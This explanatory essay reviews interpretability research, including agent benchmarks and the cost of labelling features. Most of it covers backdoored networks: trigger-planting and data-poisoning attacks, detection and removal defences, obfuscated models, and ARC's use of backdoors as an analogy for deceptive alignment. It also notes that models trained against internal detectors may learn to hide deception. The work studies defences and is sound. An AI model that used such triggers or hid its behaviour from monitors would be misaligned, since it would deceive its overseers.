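The agents that decompiled games could compile each attempt and see exactly which instructions were wrong. An explanation of a network has no such check. Researchers can test an explanation by intervening in the network, but they have to design the test and interpret the result, and agents often get both wrong.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers with known algorithms. Each network started as a compiled program, and further training made its weights look more natural. The agents received the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. They had to observe the activity of each part of the circuit, propose a role for it and test the proposal by intervening.

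The best model sorted 79% of the parts correctly into five categories. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. The best score for describing the whole task was 83%. Descriptions of individual parts earned at most 59% of the available points, even though the average circuit had only two parts. The stronger models usually made reasonable first guesses but failed later because of incomplete tests, broken code or unresolved hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors.

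Khan and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude explained eight of the parts correctly. This is encouraging, but Claude may have seen an analysis of the circuit in training, because other researchers had already published one.

Agents may also have to find the right feature first. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as "Portuguese", and asked them to find the best match for each among the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder. The agents wrote test sentences, measured which features responded and submitted one feature for each concept. The table compares the best agent on each measure with reference features that people selected.

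| Measure | Reference | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence: how highly the feature ranks among all features on texts about the concept | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Selectivity: how well it separates those texts from similar ones | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering: how far adding it pushes the model's output toward the concept | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

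The agents were good at finding features that correlate with a concept, but much worse at finding ones that cause the model to express it. How carefully they checked features also varied widely. Claude Opus 5 rejected a candidate cat feature after finding that it responded more strongly to "Copycat killer" than to sentences about cats. But for Portuguese, Opus 5 submitted a feature that, in the agent's own test, had scored higher on the English translation of a sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81).

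Newer models will probably do better, since scores on this benchmark rose with general ability. Looking inside the network may help agents less than it should. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that current mechanistic tools give interpretability agents no clear gains. Some agents rely entirely on testing a model's behaviour.

### The cost of labelling a million features

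Even with better agents, labelling a large model would be a lot of work. Suppose a dictionary has a million features, and a person who works 2,000 hours a year needs ten minutes to label one. Suppose also that an agent uses 100,000 tokens per label, which is enough for several experiments and costs 30 cents at $3 per million tokens. (In the tests by Tan and colleagues, nine of the ten agents averaged five to nine requests to the measuring tool per search.) The table also assumes that explaining an interaction between two features takes as long as labelling one.

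| Work | Items | One person | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every feature | 1 million | 83 years | $300,000 |
| Explain 100 interactions per feature | 50 million | 4,200 years | $15 million |
| Check every pair | 500 billion | 42 million years | $150 billion |

A million labels would therefore be cheap, but a large model could need many more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. At 30 cents each, a billion labels would cost $300 million. Checking 100 interactions per feature would cost $15 billion, and checking every pair would be infeasible.

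The effort required therefore depends mainly on how many interactions matter, and on whether an interaction found in one context also holds in others. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku are discouraging on the second point, because researchers had to draw a new one for each prompt. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. If each took a day to explain by hand, as the three simple circuits in OpenAI's sparse models did, a million would take 4,000 working years.

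Errors are a bigger problem than the price. If 79% of a million labels were right, 210,000 would be wrong. A person could check 1,000 random labels in about four weeks and estimate the error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, but would not know which of the other 999,000 were wrong.

### What is easier with networks

In some ways, networks are easier to study than programs. A debugger can read and change any value in a running program, but flipping one bit may crash the program. Raising one activation in a network by 1% usually changes the output only slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training, can estimate the effect of a small change to each activation. Researchers can also rerun the same prompt thousands of times, making a different change each time.

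Larger changes can be misleading because networks sometimes compensate for them. For example, if two parts of a network can each produce the right answer, but the second is active only when the first is missing, removing the first has no effect on the answer, so the first part looks useless. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists this among the obstacles to complete reverse engineering. It adds that experiments become more complicated when a model uses tools, samples its words at random and takes part in long conversations.

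Researchers may be able to reuse what they learn if the same patterns recur in different models. Nanda suggests training a toy network on a behaviour, working out its circuit, and scanning a large model for the same pattern. Magin mentions the induction head as a possible first example. This attention component finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. A match would be only a clue, since similar-looking circuits can do different things. Even so, a collection of such patterns could partly make up for networks' lack of shared libraries.

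Researchers can also train networks to be more legible, but people analysing someone else's binary don't have that option. Leo Gao, who helped train the sparse models at OpenAI, compares their circuits with one found in GPT-2 in 2022. The older circuit involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In a sparse model, half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. But Gao acknowledges in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that random neurons from these models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

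### Complete understanding or useful parts

Gao wants to keep working toward complete understanding. Gao argues that testing a model from the outside is like adding print statements to a faulty program, since each one reveals only a little and together they may give a misleading picture, while a debugger can expose several false assumptions at once. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may also stop working in a future model without warning. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures available, but Gao considers this a useful baseline for measuring progress and hopes to reach an interpretable GPT-1, then GPT-2.

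Amodei wants something like a medical scan that is highly likely to detect problems such as deception. This requires less than complete source code, but much more than answers to a few chosen questions. In one Anthropic exercise, several teams identified a flaw that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model, and some of them used interpretability tools. In 2025, Amodei bet strongly that a reliable scan would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027.

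The DeepMind team has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, partly because it was disappointed with the results. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by how well they reconstructed activations. Contrary to the team's prediction, classifiers built on the autoencoders' features mostly failed to generalise better to unfamiliar kinds of data. The autoencoders did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for. The team now starts with a concrete task and tries the simplest method first. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that detect a chosen concept in a model's activations.

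Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change, moving away from its long-term focus on fully understanding networks and toward research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and another is that Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate why its models misbehaved. Because these reasons are about urgency, the decision is weaker evidence against complete understanding than DeepMind's disappointment is. DeepMind's team doesn't rule out that the ambitious approach could work with more time and investment.

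The DeepMind team wants to judge ambitious research by its results on practical tasks. It would have reason to reconsider if researchers repeatedly used a detailed account of a model's mechanisms to find hidden goals that prompting, probes and steering had missed. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect explanations to leave out unusual cases, so the most relevant evidence for them would be an explanation that predicted a large model's rare failures before anyone had seen them.

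Gao and Amodei would have reason to doubt their approach if the strictest scores stayed near zero even after agents had done a hundred times as much work, or if the neurons Cammarata labelled turned out to have quite different roles on new data, as the one in BERT did. Magin's hope for automation would gain support if a tool developed on one family of models could find and correctly explain circuits in another without people having to rebuild it.

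## Networks that could resist inspection

A dishonest supplier could deliberately make a network hard to inspect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a network to screen tax returns. The network is 90% accurate at spotting fraud, but the supplier has added a backdoor. A small change to the written address, such as "E 64th St." for "East 64th Street", makes the network approve the return. The supplier can then sell the right spelling to tax evaders.

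### Four tasks for an inspector

The tax authority could give an inspector any of four tasks:

| Task | What the tax authority wants to know |
|---|---|
| Detection | Did the supplier alter this network? |
| Flagging | Does this particular return contain a trigger? |
| Removal | How can it get decisions that the backdoor doesn't affect? |
| Reconstruction | Which ways of writing an address are triggers? |

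Under standard cryptographic assumptions, detection can be infeasible even for an inspector who can see all of the network's weights and internal values (white-box access).

The other tasks may still be possible. Goldwasser and colleagues compare removal to washing one's hands, which gets rid of unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Flagging can also be easier than detection, because the inspector has a particular input to examine as well as the network. But flagging one return doesn't reveal the rule behind it, so the company could sell the next customer a different spelling.

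### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study flagging as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The game concerns a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from the class and decides how likely each input is.
2. Chance picks one input, x*, as the trigger.
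3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but the two may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and has to say which of the two it is.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. If the attacker could choose the trigger, no defender could do better in general, because the attacker could take two functions that agree on almost every input and treat either one as the original. The defender could not tell from the functions which answer had been altered.

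The attacker must also commit to f before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an f that returns 1 on it and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input instead, which amounts to removing a backdoor rather than adding one. The defender would always see a function that returns 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess whether the function was f or f*.

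The random trigger is a big concession to the defender. The company in the tax example can choose whichever spellings suit it.

### Catching the trigger by a vote

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best confidence it can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

Here Θ stands for an unspecified constant factor, and d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. For functions of the form "return 1 if x is at least t", d is 1, because no t gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

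The defender tries to predict the original function's output on the suspicious input. It runs the function it received on a sample of random inputs, learns a new function from the results, and evaluates the new function on the suspicious input. It repeats this with many fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the output of the function it received, the defender reports a trigger.

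The sample has to be large enough to learn from, but small enough that it probably contains no altered answers. Suppose d is 1,000 and the attacker may change one answer in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs then has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered answer. If it contains none, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average. The vote corrects for the contaminated samples, since they are a minority. The proof by Christiano and colleagues limits the defender's overall chance of losing to about 15 × d × ε, which is 1.5% here. If the attacker could change one answer in 10,000, the limit would be 150%, which is no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

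No strategy avoids this dependence on d. By definition, there are d inputs on which the class allows any combination of answers. If only those inputs occur, the attacker can change the answer on one of them and leave the rest unchanged, and the other d − 1 answers contain no information about the one that changed.

For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the 1.5% guarantee would hold only if the attacker changed at most one answer in a trillion. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on such a network.

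### When a fast defence exists

The vote works with any sufficiently accurate learning method, so if a fast method can learn a class's functions from random examples, the defender can use it. Christiano and colleagues therefore conclude that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, as long as ε is small enough.

The reverse isn't true. Consider a class of functions whose answers are all random. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker can't find an f* close to f, and the defender has nothing to fear. Yet no fast method can learn such functions, because the answers in a sample say nothing about the rest. (Christiano and colleagues prove this in a setting where programs can consult a shared random function, and conjecture that it also holds for ordinary programs.)

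Logic circuits are much harder to defend. If one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and indistinguishability obfuscation (which hides which of two equivalent programs someone started from) both exist, then no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing on circuits of polynomial size, even if the attacker changes the output for only one input. A defender with unlimited time would win almost every game, so the circuit contains the evidence, but extracting it takes too long.

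Neural networks can imitate logic circuits, so if these assumptions hold, no fast defence can work for every network, though this is again a worst-case result.

A decision tree checks one bit of the input after another until it reaches an end point, or leaf, which gives the answer. It can resist inspection because few inputs reach its deep leaves. If all inputs are equally likely, each further check halves the number of inputs that get that far, so a leaf 15 checks deep receives one input in 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

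Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the attacker may change at most one answer in a billion. The trigger reaches a leaf of the original tree after *a* checks and a leaf of the altered tree after *b* checks. At least one input in 2^(*a*+*b*) reaches both leaves, and every such input gets a changed answer. Since 2³⁰ is about a billion, *a* + *b* must be at least 30.

But the trigger is a random input to the original tree. The chance that a random input needs 15 or more checks is at most 1,000 / 2¹⁵, or about 3%, so the altered tree nearly always needs at least 16 checks on the trigger. The defender can count the checks and report any input that needs 15 or more. At most 3% of ordinary inputs cause a false alarm, and at most 1.5% of triggers go undetected.

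This defence runs the tree once and learns nothing from other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it looks at how the function arrived at its answer. They would like more such defences but have few examples. For logical formulas, a defender might look for a gate that receives a combination of values it rarely gets. Thomas Read found a formula on which this fails. It differs from a much simpler formula on only one input, yet each of its gates receives every combination of values at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in another form makes the rare event visible again, so a defender might have to simplify a formula before inspecting it.

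### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the trigger, but assume the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. Suppose a network estimates house prices, and prices rise in a straight line with floor area. The network gives a price of 210,000 for 80 square metres and 250,000 for 100. A defender who wants the price for 120 square metres can extend the line and get 290,000. If someone has altered the network to answer 900,000 for exactly 120 square metres, the defender's estimate is unaffected, because the defender never asks the network about 120.

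The defender repeats this with many pairs of points and takes the median, so a few altered answers do no harm. If the network takes more than one input quantity, each pair has to lie on a straight line with the input in question. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to choose these pairs so that each point, on its own, is an ordinary random input. An attacker can't have altered the network's answers to many such inputs without making it less accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labelled examples.

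The number of questions the defender must ask doesn't grow with n, the number of input quantities, whereas learning the line from scratch takes at least about n labelled examples. But the method loses precision, because random points tend to be far from the input of interest, which magnifies small errors in the network's answers by a factor of roughly n. Within that margin of error, the attacker can still push the answer up or down. A refined method removes any consistent push, provided that the noise in the correct answers isn't malicious.

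Similar methods work for polynomials, though they lose much more precision, and for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. For the yes-or-no functions, the defender obtains a complete clean model that is almost independent of what the attacker did.

An older defence, randomized smoothing, averages a network's answers over inputs close to the given one. It works against someone who can only tamper with inputs, but a malicious supplier can alter the network's answers to all of those nearby inputs.

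All of this depends on the correct answers following a pattern. If they don't, answers to other inputs don't help with the one in question, and removing the backdoor is as hard as training a new network. Tax fraud presumably follows patterns, but not linear ones. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the data people use in practice has suitable patterns, and whether a defender who reads the network's weights could do more than one who only queries it.

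### Installing a trigger means learning it

An attacker who has a rule for making triggers can replace any trigger the defender blocks, so a lasting defence may require reconstructing the rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, finds that for one common type of attack, the rule cannot be like a digital signature, which only one person can produce.

In that attack, data poisoning, the attacker adds examples to the training data. The examples show the model giving an unwanted response whenever an input satisfies a secret rule V, and a normal response otherwise. Suppose that training on m such examples succeeds, so that the model gives the unwanted response to nearly all new triggers and to hardly any other inputs. Now define a function h that returns 1 if the trained model gives the unwanted response to x, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

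Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

where ε₁ is the share of triggers that the model misses and ε₀ is the share of other inputs to which it wrongly reacts. The attacker's training procedure has therefore turned m labelled examples into a good approximation of V, which is exactly what a learning algorithm does. A defender who has m labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good approximation.

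An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A secret key doesn't help either, because the defender can read the key if it is part of the input, and otherwise it can affect the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of sixteen numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of all sixteen numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained each model on 10,000 triggers and other lists. The defender trained a fresh copy of the same base model to identify triggers, using the same number of labelled lists. The table gives their accuracy on new lists, in percent,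 where guessing would score 50.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 |

Both rules were secret, but secrecy alone didn't protect the easy one. With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on, but only by memorising them. Lists of sixteen numbers are too short to test cryptographic hardness, but the results show that ordinary fine-tuning, which a poisoning attacker relies on, fails for both sides at the same point.

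The attacker and defender also scored about the same on three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Averaged over the four models, the attacker scored 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender scored 84%, 80% and 88%.

The theorem doesn't cover how the defender gets labelled triggers. Having the weights doesn't automatically provide any, so in practice they have to come from deliberate testing or past incidents. Kaneko also used an existing search tool to try to obtain them from a backdoored model. In this experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained every string on a secret list. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

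The defender also ends up with another neural network, which is enough to block triggers but doesn't state the rule in words.

Finally, the theorem applies only if the rule enters the model solely through the labels. It doesn't cover a supplier who controls the entire training process or edits the weights directly. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the altered function outright, which is why circuits can be indefensible there.

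### A GPT-2 with shuffled tokens

Indistinguishability obfuscation is too slow for real networks, but other methods can scramble a network with little computation. Some companies and researchers shuffle a model's internal values so that a server can run it without being able to read users' prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) tested whether interpretability tools still work on such a model. They randomly reassigned the number that stands for each token, then trained a new copy of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters.

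Florencio and Barton used a well-studied task in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". To find which parts of the model produce this answer, they copied internal values, one at a time, from a run on this prompt into a run on a prompt with a different answer, and noted which ones moved the model's output toward "Mary".

In the middle and later layers of both the ordinary and the scrambled model, the information moved from the second mention of the repeated name to the end of the sentence, so the broad outline of the circuit was still recognisable. The details were less clear. The ordinary model had mostly finished the task by layer 8, while layers 9 to 11 of the scrambled model were still changing the result. Two attention heads in layer 9 clearly helped the ordinary model but had no such clear role in the scrambled one.

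Florencio and Barton conclude that scrambling hinders detailed analysis but not coarse analysis. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because token numbers are already arbitrary. A model that starts from random weights has the same learning problem whichever number stands for "Mary", so scrambling the numbers should make no difference to what it learns. The comparison model was the original GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different text and from a different random start. Either difference could explain the blurred details. Heads in the same layer are also interchangeable at the start of training, so there is no reason to expect the same head to do the same job in two separately trained models.

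If so, the result reflects how much circuits vary between models more than it reflects obfuscation. Shuffling is a weak defence in any case, because an attack cited by Florencio and Barton recovered nearly all prompts from shuffled internal values. A better test would be to train several models on the same text, some with stronger scrambling, and check whether the scrambled models differ from the unscrambled ones more than the unscrambled ones differ from each other.

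### Whether ordinary training could hide a mechanism

A network might also contain hidden behaviour that nobody planned. ARC, where Christiano and colleagues did their work, studies backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well when its input contains signs that it is in training and differently when it doesn't. In this analogy, f is the well-behaved model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input that sets off the bad behaviour.

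The voting defence requires ε to be small compared with 1/d. ARC thinks this is a reasonable assumption for a deceptive model, because training would probably correct a model that misbehaved on more than a tiny share of the training inputs.

The random trigger is unrealistic, however, because a deceptive model's bad behaviour would depend on its own reasoning about whether it was in training. The vote also relies on newly trained models to show how an honest one would answer, and the process that made the first model deceptive might make the new ones deceptive too. Kaneko's theorem gives little reassurance either, because it applies to behaviour that the training examples demonstrate, and a deceptive model would misbehave in situations that training hardly covers.

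How worrying this is depends on whether a mechanism is hidden deliberately or through training. Someone can build a network to conceal a mechanism, and the result about circuits shows that this can, in principle, defeat every fast defence. ARC considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise.

Accidental illegibility is far more plausible, and superposition may already be an example of it. But a mechanism illegible by accident hasn't been adapted to evade any particular tool, so better tools may reveal it, much as better decompilers recover structure lost as a side effect of compilation.

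Training pressure falls between these two cases. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that training a model against a detector that reads its internal values risks teaching the model to hide deception from the detector.

Unlike the defender in the game, a developer who inspects its own model has a record of how training produced it. In the construction behind the result about circuits, anyone who knows the attacker's secret key can easily recognise the trigger. ARC suggests that information about training could help in a similar way, even if the finished network is obfuscated. Winer describes a later version of this plan, in which a tool would follow the algorithms inside a model while it trains and flag signs of deception. ARC doesn't yet have such a tool, and someone who only downloads the finished weights would have no training process to follow.
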